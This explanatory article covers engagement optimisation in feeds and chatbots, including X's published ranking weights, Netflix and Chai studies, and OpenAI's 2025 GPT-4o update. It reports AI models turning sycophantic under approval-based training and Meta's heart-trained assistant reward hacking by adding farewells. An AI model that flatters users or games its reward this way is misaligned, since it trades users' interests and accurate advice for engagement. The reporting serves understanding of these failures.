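# Engagement optimisation in recommender and chat systems: effects on user wellbeing and consent

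## What is engagement optimisation, and how does a feed do it?

Engagement optimisation is the practice of training, tuning or selecting a digital product so that people use it more. Engagement means behaviour that a company can record, such as clicks, replies, minutes watched, session length and return visits the next day. The practice developed in recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the items a person sees on services such as TikTok, Netflix or X. It has since spread to chat systems, which are conversational AI products such as ChatGPT.

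Companies optimise for engagement because it helps them make money. A service funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer, because they see more adverts. A subscription service collects the same fee from someone who watches every night and someone who watches twice a month, but the occasional viewer is more likely to cancel, so the company treats engagement as an early sign of retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. Many services have several sources of income. The Chinese short-video platform studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) earns money from adverts in the feed and from commission on both virtual gifts to live-streamers and goods that creators sell through their videos. All of this income depends on people using the app, and Luo and colleagues describe total engagement as the platform's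 central business metric. The average user receives about 400 videos a day, watches some 120 of them for five seconds or more, and spends roughly 1.8 hours in the app.

### From star ratings to watch time

Early recommenders relied largely on stated preferences, meaning what people say they want or liked when asked. Star ratings are one example. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings ten percent more accurately than its own software did, and it paid the prize in 2009. The contest made matrix factorisation famous. This technique gives each user and each film a short list of numbers, fitted so that multiplying the two lists comes close to the user's rating of the film.

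Most viewers never leave ratings, and the ratings they do leave can mislead about what they will watch. Someone may give five stars to a documentary about famine and then spend the week watching a sitcom. Clicks and plays come from every user, continuously and without extra effort. They provide evidence of revealed preferences, meaning wants inferred from what a person does. Behavioural measures can mislead too, and companies have switched between them as problems emerged. In 2012 YouTube shifted its recommendations from clicks towards watch time, because counting clicks had favoured videos with misleading titles and thumbnails. By the time Netflix replaced its star ratings with a thumbs up or down in 2017, its recommendations relied mostly on viewing behaviour.

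### How a feed builds a ranking

X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually detailed public example because it has released code for its "For You" feed. According to its May documentation (X, 2026), when a user opens the feed, the software fetches a record of their recent likes, replies and other actions, and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two main places, a store of recent posts by followed accounts and a search for posts by accounts the user doesn't follow.

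The search uses two neural networks. One turns the user's history into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the other does the same for every post. The search keeps the posts whose vectors give the largest product with the user's vector. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or containing muted words. A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, could stop about here because it doesn't need to predict engagement.

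An engagement-ranked feed next predicts how the user will respond to each remaining candidate post. X does this with a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, adapted from its Grok language model. The network estimates the probability that the user will take each of a set of actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering and following the author, but also muting, blocking and reporting. X's May documentation lists fifteen such actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walkthrough of the fuller code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions. The network infers what makes a post relevant from past engagement, not from rules written by engineers, and scores each post independently of the other candidates.

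The software then multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds the results:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

An invented example shows how much a feed's ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a feed gives likes and finished videos a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10. A typical user has a 5 percent chance of liking post A, a 1 percent chance of replying to it and a 30 percent chance of finishing its video. For post B, the chances are 2, 4 and 30 percent.

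- Post A: (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.01) + (1 × 0.30) = 0.45
- Post B: (1 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.04) + (1 × 0.30) = 0.72

Post B ranks higher, although fewer than half as many people will like it. If the weight on a reply drops from 10 to 1 and nothing else changes, both posts score 0.36. B ranks first at any reply weight above 1, and A ranks first at any weight below 1, even though the predictions are equally accurate in each case. A better neural network would not settle which order is right, because that depends on how much a reply is worth. The formula gives angry and grateful replies the same weight.

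The formula can also include terms that lower a post's score for unwelcome reactions. Suppose a report has a weight of −200, and 1 user in 10,000 reports post A while 20 in 10,000 report post B. Post A's score falls from 0.45 to 0.43 and post B's from 0.72 to 0.32, so A now ranks above B. Engagement ranking can therefore take some account of dislike, but only if users express it through an action.

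### The weights that X has published

The example weights a reply ten times as heavily as a like, as X's own code does. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reported the numbers that X published on 13 August 2026. The software vendor PostEverywhere has tabulated an earlier set that Twitter published in 2023.

| Predicted action | Twitter, April 2023 | X, August 2026 |
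|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Sharing by copied link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (general negative feedback) | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The August code weights a like at 0.5 and a report at −234. As Antipov relates, these weights multiply the predicted probability that one viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence. If a user has a 2 percent chance of liking a post and a 1 in 50,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts a little under 0.005. The day after the code appeared, X added a comment to it to correct a rumour that one report cancels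 468 likes, which people had inferred from the ratio of the two weights.

For the same reason, the weights in the table don't directly show what X values. A copied link carries forty times the weight of a like partly because people copy links much less often. The 2023 weights also multiplied the output of a different network, so the drop in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 does not by itself mean that replies now matter less.

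Published weights also go out of date. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an early analysis from New York University's social-media research centre, gave a reply the weight of 27 reposts, twice the figure in the table. Both figures may well be correct. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the file had already changed once since its release and that platforms often adjust such weights.

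Outsiders can now look up the value of a reply in X's code, but they still can't work out why a given person saw a given post. When X published an earlier version in January 2026, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, doubted that it would bring much clarity, because the Grok model's role remained unknown. The August release went further and included the code that X uses to train and run the network. But the network that produces the probabilities was trained on X's records of its users, and X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for outside experiments.

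### Re-ordering, logging and retraining

X's software adjusts the order of posts after computing the weighted sum. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, the third by about 0.44, and so on down to a floor of 0.25, which keeps one prolific account from filling the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score, and a further step spreads out similar posts. The ranking selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates. About 35 of them reach the user, with adverts in between, after a final check for spam, violence and the like.

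Some adjustments reflect a view about what the product should be. When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20, which favours conversation between acquaintances. Another rule occasionally moves a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth place. This gives newcomers an audience and gives the system evidence about posts for which it would otherwise have almost none.

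A feed also collects the data used to train its ranking network. The software records whether the user liked a post, lingered on it, swiped past it or reported it, and these records become training examples. If the network predicted a 4 percent chance of a reply, for example, the record shows whether the user replied. Retraining adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to what happened, and the next feed reflects the change. According to Antipov's description of X's rules, a negative reaction affects ranking only if the post reached that person through the home feed. This makes it less effective to share a link in a group chat and ask everybody to report the post.

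The log only contains reactions to things the feed has shown. If the system underestimates a person's interest in chess, it will show them little chess and so collect few reactions that could correct the estimate.

### Choosing versions by experiment

Luo and colleagues write that their platform's business goals determine the weights. In practice, companies settle many such choices with A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two product versions on live users. The company's software randomly assigns each user to one version, runs both for days or weeks, and compares average engagement and retention. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a gap too large for chance to explain is an effect of the version. Parts of X's August code work this way, with some of the settings that help new authors varying between experimental groups.

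A/B tests can compare versions of a button as well as ranking formulas. Suppose a video company tests whether the next video should start automatically. Five million users get autoplay and average 50.6 minutes a day, while five million others have to press play and average 50.0. Researchers often express such a gap in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average, so that they can compare effects measured on different scales. If daily viewing has an SD of 50 minutes, autoplay has added 0.012 SD, which no user would notice. But in a test of ten million people, the gap is about nineteen times the size that chance typically produces. The company can be practically certain that autoplay caused it, so it keeps autoplay and runs the next test on the new version. Many changes of this size can add up to a large increase in viewing without anyone having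 decided that people should spend their evenings on the product.

Several features suit this kind of selection because they act when a person might stop. Infinite scroll loads new items before the user reaches the bottom of the page. Autoplay continues to the next item if the user does nothing, and notifications reach people who have already left. The platform in Luo and colleagues' study opens on a full-screen video that is already playing. Swiping brings up the next video immediately, and if the user doesn't swipe, the same video repeats when it ends.

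Showing one video at a time, full screen, also gives the feed better data. When a shopper on Amazon ignores a row of suggestions, the company cannot tell whether the shopper rejected them or didn't see them. In a full-screen feed, viewers see each video at least briefly, so a swipe after half a second is as informative as a like.

People in these tests have usually given procedural consent, which means they agreed through a formal step, whatever they understood at the time. That step may be accepting terms of service or leaving a setting unchanged. The autoplay users in the example could all have consented this way without knowing that a test was running or that minutes watched would decide the outcome.

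### A bedtime campaign that changed the feed

Luo and colleagues had access to an experiment on a short-video platform in which a very small change to recommendations altered what people watched and, apparently, what the recommender learned about them. Between 29 April and 6 May 2022, the platform ran a campaign to encourage users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late. The software raised these clips' ranking scores between one and five in the morning for a randomly chosen tenth of registered users. The bonus ended for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed, so the campaign altered at most one of the 400 or so recommendations a person receives in a day, or about 0.25 percent.

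The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treated tenth with 100,000 from the remainder. In the treated group, 18.5 percent had a reminder in their feed, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group. During the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75 percent higher than the control group's. Its total use was 2.18 percent higher, which is a little over two minutes a day for an average user. These effects, equal to 0.057 and 0.020 standard deviations, are small compared with the differences between people. Users who never opened the app at night showed no change. Live-stream viewing also did not change, and the campaign had altered only the ranking of short videos.

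Total use stayed about one percent above the control group's through the sixth week after the campaign, then became indistinguishable from it. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in week eight.

Luo and colleagues call their explanation forced exploration. They argue that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity material than they would have watched, that ordinary use generated too little evidence to correct this, and that the bonus supplied the missing evidence. The feeds changed as this account predicts. For the following eight weeks, games, anime and sport took a larger share of recommendations, and books, cars and current affairs a smaller one. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had previously appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in people's feeds. Users also became more willing to watch what they were shown, but this increase was spread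 across all categories. If the clips had simply worked as advertising for celebrities, one would expect willingness to have risen most in the categories linked to celebrity entertainment.

This is good evidence that the feed changed, but weaker evidence about why. No one outside the platform observed the retraining, so Luo and colleagues infer it from the altered mix of videos. They accept that a stronger general attachment to the app could have played some part. The platform's scores also take account of the time of day, so people who form a habit of staying up later may receive more late-night content without the system having learned anything new about their tastes. The researchers also predicted that users with a moderate amount of celebrity content beforehand would show the largest shift. The estimates lean that way, but they are small relative to their margins of error.

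The study estimates that late-night use rose by 93 percent among users who saw a clip because of the campaign. The proportional rise for these users was probably a good deal smaller, because the calculation divides by an average that includes people who never use the app at night, and only people who use it at night could have seen a boosted clip.

Despite these reservations, the randomised experiment shows that a campaign against late-night viewing increased such viewing. The paper describes the later feeds as better matched to users, because people watched more of them. But the platform had launched the campaign because it assumed that watching at three in the morning was bad for people. The study did not measure sleep or mood, so it cannot show whether the extra viewing was good or bad for them.

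### What Netflix's estimate measures

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated how much engagement personalisation creates on Netflix, where most of them work. This is hard to measure because a recommender shows people things they were already inclined to watch. If a fan of dating shows sees one at the top of the screen and plays it, the recommendation may have caused the play, or the fan may have watched the show anyway.

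Their solution is a statistical model of choice, fitted to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users with some 7,000 titles to choose from. Each day a user either plays one title or plays nothing. The appeal of a title is the sum of three parts:

appeal = fit with the user's taste + bonus for being recommended + chance

The model infers taste from the sequence of titles the user has watched. The size of the bonus depends on the title and its position on the screen. To separate the bonus from taste, the researchers use the small random variation that Netflix's software introduces into its recommendations in order to learn. They then tested the model against a five-week experiment, with about a million users in each arm, that made some categories of title more prominent at the expense of others. The model's predictions of what users would watch instead, or whether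 they would switch off, correlated at 0.86 with what they did.

The researchers used the model to simulate Netflix with worse recommenders. Plain matrix factorisation, roughly the state of the art in 2015, would lower engagement by 4 percent. Showing everybody the same most popular titles would lower it by 12 percent, and choosing titles at random by 16 percent. The researchers note that the simulation may understate these losses, because people would come to trust a poor recommender less. Viewing would also be concentrated on far fewer titles under the first two systems. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, would rise by 37.5 percent under matrix factorisation and 42.5 percent under the popularity list.

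Most of the benefit of Netflix's recommendations comes from matching titles to the right people. Recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the small probability that they play it, but this effect explains under 7 percent of the gap in viewing between users who receive a recommendation and average users who do not. About 51 percent of the gap exists because Netflix picks people who were more likely to watch anyway, and 42 percent because those people also respond more strongly to the recommendation. Moderately popular titles gain the most, because people find famous titles without help and the software cannot tell who would like obscure ones.

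Engagement here means the probability that a user plays anything on a given day for more than a set number of minutes. A film that someone has looked forward to for months counts as one play, and so does an episode left running while the viewer looks at a phone. The model sets the value of a day without Netflix at zero. This is a normal convention in such models, and it leaves open whether the user would have spent the evening with a friend, asleep or on a rival service.

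The recommendation bonus does not show whether a recommendation benefited the user. The user may have been glad to learn from the home screen about a film they had never heard of, or they may have played it because it was prominent at a weak moment, such as eleven at night. A model fitted to plays returns the same bonus in both cases. Someone who assumes that people's choices show what is good for them could count the total bonus as a benefit to users. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about welfare, and say that different mechanisms would have different implications for it. The two-selves model, a formal account in which impulse and considered judgement compete for the same decision, gives the conditions under which the inference from choice to benefit fails.

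They argue that higher retention, which tends to accompany engagement, should reflect some benefit to consumers. This is a reasonable argument for a paid service. Subscribers decide each month whether to keep paying, away from the pull of the next episode, and people who get nothing from Netflix have a reason to cancel. The argument is weaker for a free feed, where leaving saves no money and may mean losing touch with friends who stay. Even a satisfied subscriber may want to keep the service but use it less.

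Surveys measure wellbeing more directly, by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10, how often they have lately felt happy, anxious or lonely, or whether they have particular symptoms of depression. In an audit of Twitter's ranking, researchers asked a question closer to the single choice: whether users wanted the posts that the feed had picked for them. Survey answers have faults too, since people misremember and like to appear sensible. But a survey lets someone report that an evening's viewing was a waste, even though Netflix's data counts it as a play.

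## How do chat systems come to be optimised for engagement?

Engagement can shape what a chat system writes, even though the system generates each reply instead of ranking existing posts. Developers train the underlying language model on scores, some of which now come from users' behaviour. They choose between trained versions with A/B tests, and they build features around the model, such as memory and notifications, that affect how often people use the system.

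A company optimises a chat system for engagement when it uses engagement to decide which changes to keep, for example by keeping a new version because more people came back. Almost any improvement may raise engagement a little, because people return to a chatbot that answers well, but a company that keeps a new version because the answers contain fewer errors is not optimising for engagement, even if more people come back.

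### Reward models

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which makes it fluent but not yet a useful assistant. Developers therefore train it further, most famously by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid annotators compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a score. The usual formula turns a difference in scores into a prediction:

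probability that an annotator prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The reward model scores two replies to predict which one an annotator will prefer. Equal scores mean each reply has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices. The chat model then writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training software changes the chat model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

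Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) based on annotators' choices between two replies trains a model to win the annotators' approval. Annotators are paid to read both replies whether or not they enjoy them, so their choices are not direct evidence of whether a user would come back the next day. But approval and engagement overlap, because annotators, like users, enjoy hearing that they are right. A reward model can learn this preference and encourage sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with or flattering people ahead of accuracy or good advice.

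The same training method works with any signal a company can record. A developer can train the reward model to predict whether a user will press thumbs-up, send another message or return tomorrow. Some of these signals measure engagement more directly than others.

### Chai trains for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, its researchers (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) call engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot, and describe retention as the overall metric that commercial operators often pursue.

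They began with GPT-J, a freely available language model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversational data had made it bland. They then built reward models from the app's logs, without asking anyone to label replies. One labelling rule counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. When that number was one, the rule labelled the last reply in every conversation a failure and all earlier replies successes. A second rule counted a reply as a success if the user didn't press the button to regenerate it.

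For each turn, Chai's chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the user received the one with the highest score. This method resembles a feed's ranking step, except that the system writes the candidates itself. Chai did not use the scores to retrain the chatbot.

In one round of live tests, a reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether the conversation continued made a chatbot's conversations 51 percent longer than they were without it. A reward model trained on users' use of the regenerate button made them 21 percent longer. The researchers then tested three reward models on new users for thirty days, comparing each with the chatbot alone.

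| Event the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Training for longer conversations produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that people reject barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points either way, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real, but the gap between the second and third may not be. The paper's abstract links a 30 percent rise in retention to conversations up to 70 percent longer, but conversations grew by 17 percent in the test that produced the 30 percent figure. The paper also still has an "X" in place of some of its numbers.

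*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo, also found that longer sessions didn't go with more return visits. The tenth of users with the most sessions had shorter conversations than average, and the tenth with the longest conversations had fewer sessions. Some of this may be a statistical artefact, which Chai's randomised comparison avoids. An average over two or three sessions varies more than an average over fifty, so occasional users will be overrepresented at both extremes of average length.

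Explicit ratings were a poor guide to engagement. Chai's users gave the full four stars to 84 percent of the replies they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length. Reply speed mattered more. Delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3 percent, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6 percent.

Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer and come back because they enjoy the conversation. Their data, like Netflix's count of plays, cannot show whether users were glad they spent the time.

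### Meta trains on love reactions

Meta tried a signal closer to approval. Users of its Meta AI assistant can press and hold a reply to attach a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this love reaction partly because it was correlated with retention. They compared users' first-day reactions with whether they were active in their second week. Users whose share of replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds.

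These correlations don't show that hearts make people return, since someone who already likes the assistant will both give hearts and return. Hearts are also rare, appearing on about one reply in a thousand. Even if they caused people to return, raising that rate by about a quarter would improve the odds of retention by only about 0.02 percent. The heart is better understood as a measure of momentary pleasure that correlates with engagement.

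The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. They checked it against ten earlier versions of the assistant, and its average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that version had produced in live tests. They then trained Llama 3, Meta's own language model, using this reward model and two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Every new version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The baseline gave the heart score no weight, a moderate version gave it 0.1 and an aggressive one 0.3.

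In a live test with about a million prompts for each version, the moderate version received 9.7 percent more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28 percent more. The 28 percent gain is solid, but the 9.7 percent gain is less so, because its margin of error runs from under 1 percent to about 19 percent, and Han and colleagues calculated that range as if every prompt came from a different person. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

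Scores from the helpfulness reward model, however, fell by 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one, and safety scores fell for both. People rarely put a heart on a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the heart model gave refusals lower scores. It was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones. The trained versions' replies were about as long as before, but more cheerful and with more exclamation marks.

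They also said goodbye more often, with the share of replies containing "bye" rising from 0.72 percent in the baseline to 2.0 percent and 2.8 percent. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, the aggressive version answered each message with a farewell. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the score through a shortcut the developers did not intend. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Chai's conversation-length rule would have penalised this behaviour, so training a chatbot on one sign of engagement can work against another.

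Han and colleagues list retention among the signals to explore next, but caution that such long-term outcomes are hard to predict from single replies.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that the model flattered them. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. It then published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

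According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

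The update then passed OpenAI's review process. Automated tests of the model looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small A/B test comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and what OpenAI calls usage patterns also gave favourable results. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

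In its account, OpenAI does not specify which usage patterns it compared. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a press investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, draws on interviews with more than forty current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said the winning version, known internally as HH, had made users more likely to return daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had begun tracking use by the hour, day, week and month in early 2023, and by April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had objected that HH was too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going.

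The two accounts are compatible, but they place engagement optimisation at different stages. The thumbs signal used in training rewarded approval. The A/B test, if the employees are right, also rewarded return visits, and a model that flattered people passed it. Nobody has published an experiment that separates the two effects, and OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment of several changes made at once. The rollback did not fully remove the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was one of those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic.

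OpenAI has since promised to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily, to test for sycophancy before release, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Later sections cover training on other goals and whether training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate the people most susceptible to it.

### Features around the model

Developers can also raise engagement without retraining the model. A memory feature, for example, carries facts about users from one conversation to the next, so they do not have to explain themselves again. It also makes switching to a rival harder, because the rival would have to start from nothing. Memory is therefore likely to raise retention even when the developer's aim is better answers.

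Personas are more directly tied to engagement. On Chai they are the product, since people come to talk to a particular character. ChatGPT began offering a choice of personalities in 2025, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", after some users complained that the newer, less flattering GPT-5 felt cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe this as a way to keep people coming back, while OpenAI presents such choices as giving users control, and they can do both.

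A follow-up question at the end of a reply may clarify what the user needs or simply prompt another turn, and the wording alone often doesn't show which. Longer conversations are a side effect if the developer adds such questions because they reduce wrong answers, but they are the purpose if the developer keeps the questions because sessions grew. Unprompted messages are less ambiguous. Some companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners, message users first when they have been away. Unless the user asked for a reminder, such a message serves much the same purpose as a notification from a social network.

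### How chat companies earn money

Each reply costs money to compute, which gives a chat company a reason to limit use that a video platform hardly has. On a flat-fee plan, a subscriber who chats all night costs more to serve than one who asks a question a day, so the company gains more from keeping subscribers than from lengthening their sessions. It also gains from whatever persuades free users to pay, which for a companion app can be the user's relationship with the companion. Replika, one of the first successful companion apps, at one point began charging for erotic messages, and distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety.

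Advertising changes the financial incentives, and ChatGPT began carrying it in 2026. In January, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts beneath answers for adults on its free tier and its $8-a-month Go plan, but keep more expensive plans free of them. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by 31 August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) put the rate at $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. These figures extrapolate from a short recent period to a full year, so a shopping peak inflates them.

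Even $3 billion a year is small for a product of this size. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, so this is about $2.50 a year per user, while an American subscriber to Go pays $96 a year. But advertising may grow relative to subscriptions. Axios (2026) cites a forecast by the advertising group WPP Media that adverts in generative AI will be worth $100 billion a year worldwide by 2030.

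In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase, so an extra hour of idle talk earns OpenAI little. Conversations are valuable when the user is deciding what to buy. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that interprets what the user intends across several turns before it runs an auction for the ad space. OpenAI therefore has a reason to get people to return often and bring their decisions to ChatGPT. It has less incentive to prolong each session than the operator of a feed that can show another advert every few swipes, though each further answer is still another place to put one.

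### What OpenAI says it optimises

Chai states that it optimises for engagement, but OpenAI's public position is different. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. The same post announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The advertising principles in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) are more direct: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

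Neither document rules out optimising for engagement in the wider sense. The August post adds that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. A subscription business needs return visits more than any other kind of engagement. A company can honestly deny optimising for time spent while selecting models by how many users return each day. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

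Their report also describes an unpublished OpenAI memo. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to company messages. He warned of severe competitive pressure, wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a list of goals. One was to raise daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year. This is good evidence that daily use was a company target, but not that anyone trained a model to meet it, because a company can also win daily users with better search or lower prices.

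The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI deliberately designed the product to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI's documents and its employees' accounts support the narrower claim that the company rewarded responses that users approved of, tracked return visits and released a model that its own testers had doubts about.

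Outsiders have few ways to check OpenAI's assurances. When adverts reached Europe, The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* pointed out that the company's privacy promises were stated principles, not audited facts, and the same is true of its statement about time spent. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, covered in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), gave an average below 15 minutes a day, with fewer than 2 percent of teenagers chatting for more than three hours straight. The average could be this low even if a few teenagers used ChatGPT very heavily. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. Many long conversations would have ended in that time anyway, and only a comparison with similar users who saw no reminder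 could show how many people stopped because of it.

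## Why can more engagement leave users worse off?

Engagement data cannot show whether people were glad of the time they spent. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) present a mathematical model in which people can spend more time on a platform even though they like it less. The platform's operator wants only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it infers what they want from what they do.

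They compare the operator to a party host. A guest finishes a bowl of crisps, and the host takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills it. The guest finishes it again and goes home wishing they had eaten less. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been a kindness. A feed contains content of both kinds, and the operator sees only how quickly users consume it.

### Two selves and one feed

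The model splits a user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and compares the visit with other ways of spending the time. The impulsive self responds only to the item on the screen. Four numbers describe the situation:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- **W** is the outside option, the value of what the user could have done in the time an item takes.
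- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- **p** is the content's moreishness, the probability that an item draws the user on to the next one by impulse.

A session has two phases. During the first, the user wants, on reflection, to be there, so impulses make no difference. This phase ends after each item with probability 1 − q, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item brings a net gain of v − W, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q).

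In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulse to continue. The chance of one extra item is p, of a second p², of a third p³, and these add up to an average of p/(1 − p) extra items. They have no value to the reflective self, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the two phases gives the expected utility of a session, E[S], and its expected length, E[T]:

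E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first expression is negative, the reflective self foresees this and stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that W is 1 and v is 1.5. The operator starts with content that has no impulsive pull and tries two changes.

| Version of the feed | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
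| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 7 |

An A/B test comparing average session length would show the same 40 percent gain for both changes, although one removes four-fifths of the user's benefit and the other increases it. More detailed records of session length don't always help, because swapping the values of p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged as long as the user keeps coming back. If items are worth 3 instead of 1.5, a feed with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9 gives a utility of 16, but swapping the two values reduces it to 1.

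The operator also gets little warning of trouble from its data, because sessions are longest just before the user quits. With v back at 1.5 and q at 0.9, sessions lengthen steadily as p rises, reaching 15 items at p = 5/6. At that point the user is exactly as well off with the app as without it, and at any higher p the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who delete their accounts "cold turkey", often after using them heavily.

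### When engagement is a good guide

An operator sets p, q and v only indirectly, through its choice of topics, formats and lengths. Each choice produces some combination of the three, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold. Whether longer sessions mean users are better off depends on the shape of this manifold.

Optimising for engagement leads to the content that users value most if the more valuable items also hold interest for longer and none of the items has much impulsive pull. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of calculus tutorials, where the one with the most views may simply be the best.

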